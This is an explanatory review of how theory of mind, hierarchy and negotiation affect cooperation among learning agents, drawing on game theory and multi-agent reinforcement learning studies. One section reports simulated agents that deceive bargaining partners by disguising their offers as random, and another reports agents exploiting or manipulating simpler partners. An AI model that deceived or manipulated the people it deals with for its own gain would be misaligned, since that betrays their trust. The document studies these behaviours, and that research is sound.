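# Theory of mind, hierarchy and negotiation as sources of cooperation among learning agents

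## What makes cooperation hard for agents that learn?

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour to obtain more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several such agents in a shared environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. The agents may all have the same goal, like robots in one warehouse, or one agent's gain may be exactly another's loss, as in chess. Most situations are what game theorists call mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, drivers at a junction all want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first.

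In mixed-motive games, agents that pursue their own reward often end up in conflict even when they would all gain from cooperating. Researchers have looked for remedies in features of human and animal social life. One is theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict others' behaviour by attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to them. Another is hierarchy. It can be informal, where one agent regularly yields to another, or formal, where the rules give one agent powers that the others lack. The third is negotiation, in which agents make proposals and reach agreements before they act. How much these remedies can help depends on why cooperation failed.

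### Learning while others learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, and a learning algorithm adjusts that policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The agent aims to maximise the sum of rewards over time, with a discount factor between 0 and 1 setting how much later rewards count.

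The standard algorithms assume a stationary environment, which Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, explain as one where the same action in the same state brings the same reward, on average, whenever the agent tries it. Past experience is a reliable guide in such an environment, but a second learner makes the environment non-stationary. Suppose an agent has learned that one of two paths to a food source is usually empty. If another agent learns the same thing, the path fills up, and the first agent's experience is out of date even though the path itself has not changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected reward can shift while its own policy stays fixed, because the others have updated theirs, so the convergence proofs for single-agent algorithms no longer apply.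 The simplest approach, independent learning, ignores the problem by having each agent treat the others as part of the environment. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, note that performance suffers as a result.

This instability affects even agents with identical goals. Mixed motives add a separate problem, because learning may converge on an outcome that is bad for everyone.

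### Three small games

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player could do better by changing only its own. It is a natural place for self-interested players to settle, but the definition does not guarantee a good outcome.

The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017) tells the usual story: the police offer each of two suspects freedom for testifying against the other. If both stay silent, each serves one year; if both testify, each serves two; a suspect who stays silent while the other testifies serves three. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give the game these payoffs, where higher is better and the first number in each cell goes to the player who picks the row:

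| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 4 instead of 3 by defecting against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 by defecting against a defector. Defection is better either way, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and both players get 1 when they could have had 3. This is a social dilemma, in which each player is tempted to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off if all do it. Leibo and colleagues split the temptation into greed (getting 4 rather than 3) and fear (getting 0 rather than 1).

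The game of Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. Swerving is the cooperative move, but the first driver to swerve loses face.

| Chicken | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Players still have a motive of greed but not of fear, because against a defector, swerving gives 1 and crashing gives 0. One player must yield to avoid a crash, and each wants it to be the other. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one player swerves and the other doesn't. In the third, both choose at random and swerve half the time, so they crash in one round out of four and average 2 each.

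In Battle of the Sexes a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football.

| Battle of the Sexes | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to meet but prefer different places. Each gets two points for meeting at its favourite place, one for meeting at the other, and none if they miss each other. Neither is tempted to betray the other, since neither gains by leaving once they have met, but they have to settle on the same place. In the equilibrium where they choose at random, each goes to its own favourite two times in three. They then miss each other five times in nine and average two thirds of a point each, which is less than either would get from meeting at its less favoured place.

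Cooperation can fail because the incentives are bad, because the players have no way to choose among several equilibria, or because neither knows what the other intends. A fourth game, the Stag Hunt, isolates the last cause. In the version that Leibo and colleagues use, two players who both cooperate get 4 each, two who both defect get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0 while its partner gets 3. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and the best outcome for both. But if a player believes its partner will cooperate with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 4*p* from cooperating and 1 + 2*p* from defecting, so cooperating is better only if *p* is above one half. Two players who don't want to exploit each other can therefore still end up with 1 each because neither trusts the other enough.

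Theory of mind helps most directly when agents fail to cooperate because they do not know what their partners will do. In the Stag Hunt, an agent that can tell its partner intends to cooperate does best by cooperating too. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, theory of mind does not help agents cooperate, because defection is the better reply even when an agent can predict the other's move perfectly. In Chicken, it may help an agent exploit its opponent, because an agent that can predict when its opponent will swerve can safely drive on.

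Hierarchy can influence which equilibrium players reach. In Chicken, if both players expect the lower-ranked one to yield, that player has no reason to resist within the round, since yielding gives a payoff of 1 and resisting gives 0. With six players, every pair needs a settled expectation about who will yield. Formal authority can also change the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a fine of more than 1 for each defection makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does.

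Negotiation works best when neither side gains by breaking the agreement. In Battle of the Sexes, talk may be enough, because a player who has promised to meet at the opera has no reason to go elsewhere. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by breaking a promise to cooperate, so the agreement needs some means of enforcement. Chicken falls between the two. A promise that both will swerve is fragile, because each player gains by going straight if the other swerves, but an agreement to take turns swerving is an equilibrium in every round and gives each player an average payoff of 2.5.

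### What repetition changes

Most agents meet more than once, so in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they can reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, recall the Folk Theorem, a classic result which holds that, in a long enough game, almost any division of payoffs can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what it could secure alone. The repeated game therefore has many equilibria, good and bad, instead of a single bad one, and theory does not predict which of them learners will reach.

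Wolfe and Plotkin then simulated 2,500 learners in a version of the game where a cooperator bears a cost *c* to give its partner a benefit *b*. Let *r* be the increase in the partner's probability of cooperating when the learner has cooperated rather than defected. One extra unit of cooperation costs *c* and brings back *b* times *r*, so it is worthwhile only when *r* exceeds *c*/*b*, which was one half in the main simulations. When all the learners adjusted their strategies at the same rate, the whole population ended in permanent defection. When the rates varied around the same average, with the game's payoffs unchanged, the population moved to a strategy that returns cooperation and forgives some defections, and its payoffs were close to the best possible. This happened because the slow learners kept reciprocating long enough for the others to benefit from reciprocating too.

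Other details of learning matter as much. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, modelled two learners who could contribute to a common good or let their environment drift towards collapse. With a discount factor below 0.7 the pair always ended in defection, and above 0.85 always in cooperation. In between, the outcome depended on their starting strategies. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, with high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection depending on the learning rate and the discount factor. Tests of a new mechanism that appears to produce cooperation therefore need to include the same learners without it, because some would have cooperated anyway.

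### Cooperation as a course of behaviour

In the payoff tables, cooperating is a single move, but in most real situations an agent has to learn to cooperate over many steps and with partial information. Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the sequential social dilemma to capture this. It consists of a game played over time in a changing environment, a set of policies that count as cooperative, and a set that count as defecting. To test whether a game qualifies, researchers train agents of both kinds, play them against each other in every combination, and enter the average long-run rewards in a two-by-two table. The game qualifies if that table has the structure of a social dilemma. The line between the two kinds of policy is partly a matter of judgement, since an agent can be more or less cooperative.

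Their 2017 experiments used two such games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each. Either can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the target for a while. Firing earns no points and only serves to leave the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million training steps, agents used the beam often where apples grew back slowly or where a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less where apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt a prey. When one catches it, every hunter nearby receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Agents hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger.

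The experimenters also varied the size of the neural network that controlled each agent, which limits how complex a strategy it can learn. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of the skills involved. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, so a larger network helped agents learn to defect. In Wolfpack, hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone, so a larger network helped them learn to cooperate. Both games can produce the payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so one could not have predicted these opposite effects from the table alone.

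Patience can also help or hinder cooperation, and it helps only when the benefits of cooperation come later. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games, the reverse of what Barfuss and colleagues found. The likely reason, at least for Gathering, is that shooting a rival takes time now but yields more apples later, whereas in the collapsing environment the damage from defection comes later.

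These networks were very small, with two layers of 32 units, so the result does not establish a general law about intelligence. Capability is also a poor predictor of cooperation among language models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that the company behind a model explains more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied tasks in which agents lose nothing by helping, and its results suggest that poor performance does not always reflect unwillingness to help. OpenAI's o3 used bargaining terms such as "leverage" 373 times in its reasoning, while GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever reasoned about withholding help and still did badly because it handled the task poorly.

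Newer training methods have not removed the original problem either. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) tested a widely used algorithm on a game in which three of five agents must each give up one point to pull a lever so that the other two can leave and collect ten points each. The group could earn 17 points per episode, but independent learners never learned to pull the lever and earned nothing.

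### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A claim that cooperation improved can mean several things. The usual measures come from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), which studied agents harvesting a common-pool resource, a shared stock that renews itself but collapses if the group takes too much. These agents, too, could temporarily remove each other from the game.

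| Outcome | Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Less conflict | Peace: the average number of agents not knocked out | Whether the agents obtain anything |
| Higher total payoff | Efficiency: the sum of all agents' rewards per time step | Who receives them |
| Fairer shares | Equality: 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality | Whether everyone is equally poor |
| Longer survival | Sustainability: the average time at which agents collect rewards | How much they collect |

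Episodes in these games have a fixed length, so the last measure tracks how long the resource lasts, as a proxy for whether the group would survive. Total payoff is also called social welfare. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) keeps the four measures and adds the payoff of the worst-off agent, which neither the total nor the equality index shows.

The outcomes can move in opposite directions even in a two-player game. In Chicken, for example, players who used to swerve at random might settle into a pattern where the same one always yields. Crashes then fall from one round in four to none, and the total payoff rises from 4 to 5, but the player who yields drops from an average of 2 to 1.

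Perolat and colleagues found that agents' total payoff could rise along with conflict. Their agents first became so good at harvesting apples that the apples ran out, and their total harvest fell to less than half of what untrained agents had collected. Then the agents learned to shoot each other. With some of them always out of action, the apples had time to grow back, and both total payoff and sustainability recovered. Inequality grew on maps where walls made it easier to keep others out of a region.

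A clear example is Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns no reward itself. Mohamed and colleagues trained five agents in this game, building several kinds of concern for others into their rewards. Agents that each received credit for the others' average reward collected the most apples, 1,530 in total, but the poorest of the five ended with nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Agents trained to avoid being ahead of or behind the rest collected about 12% fewer apples, but each got roughly a fifth of the apples and did roughly a fifth of the cleaning.

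## How does an agent model another agent's mind, and does deeper modelling pay?

An agent cannot observe its partner's intentions, so it must infer them from what the partner does. The partner may be doing the same, in which case the reasoning can continue indefinitely. A's best move depends on what B will do, which depends on what B expects A to do, which depends on what B thinks A expects, and so on. Every practical method stops this chain somewhere, and the stopping point is the agent's order of theory of mind. An order-0 agent models only its partner's behaviour, an order-1 agent models its partner's mind, and an order-2 agent models its partner's model of the agent's mind.

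Agents that model others more deeply usually do better in competition. When the players need to coordinate, extra depth soon stops helping, and an agent that reasons too deeply about a simple partner can do worse as a result.

### From tracking behaviour to simulating a learner

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, give one complete set of rules for modelling another agent's mind. To study why people seem to reason about each other only to a limited depth, they built agents of different orders and had them play the same two-action games repeatedly.

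Their order-0 agent treats its partner like a biased coin whose bias may drift. It holds an estimate of how likely the partner is to take a given action, along with a measure of its own uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability that it predicted, and let *a* be 1 if the partner took the action and 0 if not. After each round:

new estimate = old estimate + weight × (*a* − *p*)

The weight is larger when the agent is less certain and when it expects its partner to change faster. The agent stores its estimate as log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which keeps *p* between 0 and 1. If the agent expects no change, its prediction settles at the frequency of the partner's past choices, a rule that game theorists call fictitious play. The agent then compares the expected payoffs of its two actions and usually picks the better one.

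An order-1 agent assumes that its partner is an order-0 agent applying this rule to it. The rule's input is the order-1 agent's own past moves, so it can use the rule to work out what its partner currently expects. It still has to infer the partner's learning speed, and how often the partner picks the worse action, from the partner's choices.

From order 2 upwards, an agent must also estimate its partner's order. An order-*k* agent simulates a partner of each order from 0 to *k* − 1 and gives each order a probability. It never considers that its partner might be of order *k* or higher. Its prediction is the average of the simulations, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose an order-2 agent thinks orders 0 and 1 are equally likely, and an order-0 partner would go to the football with probability 0.9 but an order-1 partner with probability 0.2. If the partner goes to the football, the agent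 becomes 82% sure that its partner is order 0 (odds of 9 to 2).

These agents know both players' payoffs. An agent that is unsure of its partner's motives has to infer them as well. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem.

### Three rounds by hand

Battle of the Sexes illustrates the rules. Agent A prefers the opera and agent B the football, with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 as before. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B comes to the opera, or B's estimate of the chance that A comes to the football. An agent's favourite place has an expected payoff of 2*p* and the other place 1 − *p*, so the favourite is better when *p* is above one third. To keep the arithmetic short, both agents start at *p* = 1/2 and never choose at random. After each round, they move *p* halfway towards 1 if the other agent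 went to their favourite place, and halfway towards 0 if it did not.

When two order-0 agents play each other, each goes to its own favourite place in round 1, and they miss. Each lowers *p* to 1/4, which is below one third, so in round 2 each gives way and goes to the other's favourite, and they miss again. Having seen the other give way, each raises *p* to 5/8, and in round 3 both return to their own favourites. They keep alternating like this and never meet.

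If A is instead an order-1 agent, it works out that B's estimate starts at 1/2 and that B will therefore go to the football, so A goes there too. B's estimate rises to 3/4 and then to 7/8, and the two meet at the football every time.

If both are order 1, each assumes the other is a stubborn order-0 agent and gives way, so A goes to the football while B goes to the opera. In the full model, each would notice that its prediction had failed and revise its view of how fast the other learns, but both would be making the same revision.

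| Pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Points for A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both order 0 | A opera, B football | A football, B opera | A opera, B football | 0, 0 |
| A order 1, B order 0 | Both football | Both football | Both football | 3, 6 |
| Both order 1 | A football, B opera | A football, B opera | A football, B opera | 0, 0 |

In the mixed pair, A models its partner's mind but earns half as much as B, which doesn't, because A picks the best move for the current round only, as Devaine and colleagues' agents do. If A, still an order-1 agent, planned ahead, it could do better by going to the opera in round 1, knowing that it would be alone there. B's estimate would fall to 1/4, B would come to the opera in rounds 2 and 3, and A would finish with 4 points to B's 2. The pair's total would drop from 9 to 6. A can therefore use the same model of B's mind to accommodate B or to manipulate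 it, depending on how far ahead A looks.

### What other methods assume and what they cost

Explicit models of this sort dominate the field. *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* (2025) cites a systematic review which found that 65% of computational approaches used formal representations such as Bayesian models or epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, still calls Bayesian theory of mind the mainstream way to handle uncertainty. The alternatives differ in what they assume about the other agent.

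Economists developed fixed-level reasoning, mostly for games that people play once. In the beauty contest, for example, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Level-0 players pick at random, so their average is about 50. A level-1 player expects that and names 33, a level-2 player expects 33 and names 22, and so on. Level-*k* models assume that everyone else is exactly one level down, whereas the cognitive hierarchy model assumes a mixture of lower levels. Both need little computation, since each level adds only one best reply. But the player learns nothing about the particular person it faces, and all its reasoning depends on a guess about what level 0 does. Devaine and colleagues quote an estimate that about 20% of human players are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2, with fewer at each level above.

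Interactive POMDPs are much more demanding. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard way to plan when an agent cannot see the whole situation. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and updates these probabilities as it observes more. In 2005, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extended this so that the agent also assigns probabilities to models of its partner. A model may include the partner's preferences, its beliefs, and its beliefs about the agent. When the partner acts, the agent multiplies each model's probability by the probability that such a partner would have acted that way, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The agent then picks the action with the best long-run payoff, taking into account how that action will affect the partner's beliefs.

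This requires a prior list of possible partners, and the computation needed for planning grows quickly. To value a single move, an order-2 agent has to work out how each possible order-1 partner would plan, and each of those plans contains a plan for every possible order-0 agent. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) applied the framework to a bargaining game with only twelve rounds and a handful of player types. Even there, they searched the tree of future moves directly only for order-0 agents, and used a sampling-based planner for orders 1 and 2.

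Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tried to avoid the hand-written models by training a neural network to predict what agents would do next from observations of them moving around small grids. One part of the network condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that describes its character. A second part does the same for the current episode, to capture the agent's current state of mind, and a third combines the two into a prediction. For simple agents that moved at random with fixed preferences, the network's predictions came close to those of an ideal Bayesian observer. The network also passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which a child must understand that Sally will look for a toy where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it.

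Most of the work here happens in training, which used 1,000 agents of each kind in the first experiment. After that, a prediction takes one pass through the network, with no search. The method relies on new agents resembling the ones in training, and predictions became worse when they didn't. The network's task was also made easier because it saw the whole grid and every move. It only observed and never acted, so the agents had no reason to model it, which avoided the regress of agents modelling each other's models that makes theory of mind hard in games.

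More recently, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) returned to explicit models in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent prefers actions that lead to outcomes it wants and reduce its uncertainty. Their agent keeps its own beliefs about the world separate from what it thinks its partner believes. To plan, it predicts the partner's likely move from the partner's supposed beliefs, weighs its own moves against that prediction, and considers what each of them would see next. It repeats this for three steps.

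They tested it on a grid of nine squares. In one task, two agents had to swap corners, and if they entered the same square they were stuck for good. Two agents without theory of mind both took the shortest route through the centre and collided. When one of them had theory of mind, it expected the other to go through the centre and went around. In the other task, both agents knew of one apple. The agent with theory of mind left it to its partner and found another elsewhere. When neither agent had theory of mind, both went for it and one got nothing.

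These are demonstrations more than tests, since Pitliya and colleagues report no statistics across repeated runs. The agent knew its partner's goals in advance and reasoned only at order 1. The computation grows exponentially with the number of agents, although the planner saves some work by dropping unlikely branches. As in the hand-worked example, the agent with theory of mind made the concession, by taking the longer route or gambling on an uncertain apple. Pitliya and colleagues did not pair two such agents. Each might give way to the other, which is how two order-1 agents fail in Battle of the Sexes.

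### Depth in competition and in coordination

Devaine and colleagues paired agents of orders 0 to 4 in all 25 combinations, a comparison missing from the smaller demonstrations. They simulated each pairing 500 times in each of two games and compared the accumulated payoffs after 512 rounds. The games were Battle of the Sexes and hide-and-seek, a zero-sum game in which the seeker wins if both players choose the same place and the hider wins if they choose differently.

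In hide-and-seek, the deeper agent beat the shallower one in every pairing of unequal depth. An order-1 agent could predict an order-0 opponent very well, while the order-0 agent was almost always wrong about its opponent's next move, because an order-1 agent knows what its opponent expects and can do the opposite. But the advantage shrank as the gap in depth grew, so an order-4 agent won less against an order-0 opponent than an order-1 agent did. A deeper agent has to distinguish more possible types of opponent, which makes its predictions less accurate. Devaine and colleagues call this an informational cost of sophistication, and it exists even if deeper reasoning takes no extra effort.

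In Battle of the Sexes, by contrast, agents of different orders coordinated well, and the shallower partner predicted the deeper one accurately. Order-1 agents with deeper partners earned the highest payoffs. (In the hand-worked example the order-0 agent got the best deal, but this depended on fixed starting beliefs and error-free choices.) Once both agents were at order 2 or above, neither their exact depth nor the difference between them affected the result.

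The pairings that failed were order 0 with order 0 and order 1 with order 1. In these pairs, the agents' predictions were right only half the time. The reason is the symmetry in the three rounds above. Two identical agents do the same thing at the same time, but this game requires one to insist and the other to give way.

Two order-2 agents are just as identical, yet they succeed. Neither can recognise the other as an equal, so each has to decide whether its partner is order 0 or order 1, and the game rewards them only if they reach different answers. With the starting beliefs of the hand-worked example, the four possibilities are:

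| A takes B for | B takes A for | A goes to | B goes to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | Order 0 | Football | Opera | Miss |
| Order 1 | Order 1 | Opera | Football | Miss |
| Order 0 | Order 1 | Football | Football | Meet |
| Order 1 | Order 0 | Opera | Opera | Meet |

An agent gives way if it believes its partner is order 0, because it expects the partner to insist, and insists if it believes its partner is order 1, because it expects the partner to give way. In the simulations, chance differences early on pushed the two agents towards different beliefs, which successful coordination then reinforced. One agent nearly always ended up convinced that its partner was order 0 and the other that its partner was order 1, though both were wrong. Pairs at orders 3 and 4 also settled on unequal beliefs most of the time. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, identical agents almost always believed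 each other to be of the highest order they could model.

This understanding is fragile because the agents' coordination depends on their mistakes being compatible. In the worked example, the agent with the lower opinion of its partner gets the smaller payoff.

Devaine and colleagues then asked which orders would survive natural selection. They used replicator dynamics, in which each type's share of the population changes at a rate equal to that share times the type's payoff minus the population's average payoff. When the population played only hide-and-seek, order 0 died out first, then order 1, then orders 2 and 3, leaving only order 4, the deepest available. When it played only Battle of the Sexes, order 0 disappeared quickly and the population settled into a stable mixture of orders 1 and 2. The final mixture did not depend on the starting one.

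The mixture is stable because the pairwise payoffs favour whichever type is rare. Order-1 agents cannot coordinate with one another, so an order-2 newcomer does well among them. An order-1 newcomer also does well among order-2 agents, since order-1 agents earn most with partners that model more deeply.

Most social life contains both games, so Devaine and colleagues also varied the proportion of each. When the share of coordination games passed a certain threshold, agents deeper than order 2 largely disappeared. This threshold was lower when games lasted longer. They also added two types of agent without theory of mind, Nash equilibrium players and simple reinforcement learners. The equilibrium players never survived, and the reinforcement learners survived only when games were short.

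The ranking depends on the choice of games. Devaine and colleagues note that their agents take the selfish option at every order in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, depth can help. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, simulated two hunters on a line of 16 positions, with a rabbit that either could catch alone and a stag that needed both of them. Pairs went for the rabbit when they reasoned shallowly about each other and for the stag when they reasoned more deeply. But Yoshida and colleagues also showed that shallow agents behave exactly the same way if their rewards are changed to make them care about each other's payoff, so cooperation alone does not prove deep reasoning. Identifying a partner's depth from its behaviour also took about sixty moves, which is longer than many real encounters last.

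### When mistaken beliefs pay

The agents in those simulations start with reasonable beliefs and improve them over hundreds of rounds. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, asked what evolves when agents meet once, cannot learn about each other and may be badly mistaken. They used the incremental centipede game, in which two players take turns to either take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or leave it to double. With four turns, the payoffs are:

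| Game ends when | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at step 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Player 2 takes at step 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Player 1 takes at step 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Player 2 takes at step 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody takes | 6.40 | 1.60 |

At step 4, player 2 does better to take 3.20 than to wait and get 1.60. Player 1 can foresee this and should take at step 3. By the same reasoning, player 2 should take at step 2 and player 1 at step 1. People rarely take at step 1, and most experimental games end between a third and two thirds of the way through.

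Each simulated agent inherited a belief about when other players will take, from step 1 up to never, and a reasoning depth from 0 to 4. An agent of depth 0 acts at the step it believes in. An agent of depth 2 that believes in step 3 reasons that a partner of depth 1 would expect it to take at step 3 and would therefore take at step 2, so it takes at step 1. Each stage of the reasoning had some chance of being off by one step in either direction. Lenaerts and colleagues let a population of 500 evolve, with successful combinations of belief and depth spreading by imitation, and looked for the error rate and strength of selection at which the agents' behaviour best matched that of real players.

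At the error rate that gave the best match, about 19%, most agents had some theory of mind. Depth 2 was the most common and depths above 3 were the rarest, although deeper reasoning carried no penalty. The agents consistently expected others to wait longer than anyone actually did. Reasoning made up for this error, because an agent that believes nobody will ever take, and then reasons back a few steps, ends up taking around the middle of the game.

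The mistake benefits both players. If the game ends at step 3 instead of step 1, player 1 gets 1.60 instead of 0.40 and player 2 gets 0.40 instead of 0.10. An agent with accurate beliefs cannot reach that outcome in a population of early takers. Under strong selection, the most optimistic belief combined with depth 3 could compete with the textbook strategy of taking at once, but only if reasoning was noisy enough. With an error rate of 6% or less, the textbook strategy won.

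The optimism disappeared in a version of the game where the pot doesn't grow. Agents with no theory of mind and accurate, pessimistic beliefs did best, and they took early. The prospect of a larger pot is therefore what made deeper reasoning and mistaken beliefs useful.

Devaine and colleagues and Lenaerts and colleagues both find order 2 near the top, but their agreement is weaker than it looks. The centipede result comes from a model tuned to human data, and it depends on how the agents reason. The best-fitting rule lets an agent keep its earlier conclusion unless moving one step forward would benefit it. With two simpler rules, the fit favoured depths 0 and 1. The two studies also disagree about order 0, which died out in the repeated games but survived in the centipede game. In a summary for *ToM4AI 2026*, the workshop proceedings edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, Lenaerts and colleagues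 attribute such differences to learning, repetition and stronger selection in the earlier model. They add that when a 2025 follow-up let several ways of reasoning compete, one resembling wishful thinking came to dominate. They also warn that people may interpret the behaviour of such agents as deception.

### Deceiving the shallow and suspecting the simple

Alon and colleagues found that deception emerges when an agent that seeks only reward can plan against a partner that models other agents less deeply. In their game, the same pair plays twelve rounds. In each round, the sender proposes how to split one unit of money and the receiver accepts or refuses. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing.

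The simplest senders have no model of the receiver. Some make random offers, while others start by offering nothing, then raise the offer after a refusal and lower it after an acceptance. An order-0 receiver has to work out which type it faces. If the sender responds to refusals, the receiver should keep refusing until the offer is good. In the simulations, it pushed offers up to as much as half the money this way. Refusing a random sender doesn't raise later offers, so the receiver should accept any offer it can tolerate.

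An order-1 sender can exploit this reasoning by opening with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a responsive sender would never make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random and stops refusing them, and from then on the sender offers the bare minimum. The receiver cannot detect the deception, because a random sender is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other particular sequence.

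An order-2 receiver recognises the trick and deceives the sender in return. It refuses low offers to look like a receiver with high standards, and a stingy sender then offers more. The rules of the game still favour the sender, but the gap between their payoffs narrows.

In the cases so far, deeper modelling protects the agent that does it, but it can hurt when the partner really is simple. An order-2 receiver knows that apparent randomness may be a disguise, so it needed five rounds on average to accept that a random sender was random, while an order-0 receiver needed two. It lost little from that delay, but much more against the simple sender that starts by offering nothing and responds to refusals. A deceiver would not open so low, so the order-2 receiver ruled out deception, concluded that the offers must be random, and accepted them. The offers stayed low because the sender raised them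 only after a refusal. An order-0 receiver would have bargained the same sender up to higher offers.

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Between Prudence and Paranoia*, had already described overly sophisticated agents of this kind as paranoid, losing both trust and reward. The later study proposes the mechanism as a partial explanation of paranoia in people, though it contains only simulations. It also shows that the suspicion depends on how erratically agents normally behave. When all agents chose much more erratically, the order-2 receiver still mistook a random sender for an order-1 sender, but considered it harmless and inconsistent.

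Much of the damage arises because the order-2 receiver was designed to consider only order-1 and random senders, which left out the sender's true type. The agents of Devaine and colleagues consider every lower order, which should make this error less likely but requires more simulations and slows identification. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue, with particular reference to language models, that deciding how deeply to reason is a separate step from the reasoning itself.

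A longer list would not be enough by itself. As long as the receiver accepts every offer, a sender that would respond to refusals looks much like one that would not. To tell them apart, the receiver would have to refuse an offer it currently thinks it should accept and see whether the next one is higher.

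## Can inferring a partner's motives sustain cooperation?

The bargainers that Alon and colleagues simulated used their models of each other only to get more money for themselves. An agent could also use what it infers about its partner's motives to decide how much to value the partner's payoff. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built such an agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, which cooperates with partners it believes to be like itself.

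### Concern that depends on belief

The agent picks the action with the highest utility:

utility = own payoff + the sum, over all other players, of (belief that the player is a Bayesian Reciprocator × that player's payoff)

A Bayesian Reciprocator values its partner's payoff as much as its own if it is sure that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator, and acts selfishly if it is sure that the partner is something else. In the Give-Keep game, for example, a donor can give up 1 unit of payoff so that its partner gains 3 ("give") or do nothing ("keep"). Giving has a utility of 3 × belief − 1, where belief is the probability the agent assigns to its partner being a Bayesian Reciprocator, so the agent gives when its belief is above one third.

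Besides the Bayesian Reciprocator, the simplest simulations include selfish players, who count only their own payoff, and altruists, who count everyone's payoff equally. Players can't see each other's types. The Bayesian Reciprocator starts with a belief of 0.5 that a new partner is of its own type and splits the remaining probability equally among the other types in the simulation. After each action it updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule, the same multiplying and rescaling that an interactive POMDP uses. It also allows for errors, because players sometimes take an action they didn't intend.

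A reciprocator's behavior depends on its beliefs about its partner. To interpret Alice's refusal to give, Bob needs to know what Alice thinks of him, which brings back the regress of beliefs about beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming common knowledge. If Alice and Bob have seen the same events, and both know it, Bob can assume that Alice believes whatever an outsider would conclude from those events. One shared set of beliefs then replaces the hierarchy. The number of sets grows linearly with the number of players if all interactions are private or all are public, but it can reach 2^*N* for *N* players if different groups see different events.

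### One refusal, two meanings

The Give-Keep game shows why the shared beliefs matter. Suppose Bob is a reciprocator who initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to Alice being a reciprocator, 0.25 to her being selfish and 0.25 to her being an altruist, and every player takes the wrong action 5% of the time.

A selfish player who moves first keeps with probability 0.95, while the other two types each keep only by mistake, with probability 0.05. If Alice moves first and keeps, Bob multiplies his starting beliefs by these probabilities and gets 0.025 for reciprocator, 0.2375 for selfish and 0.0125 for altruist. His belief that she is selfish rises to 0.2375/0.275, or about 0.86.

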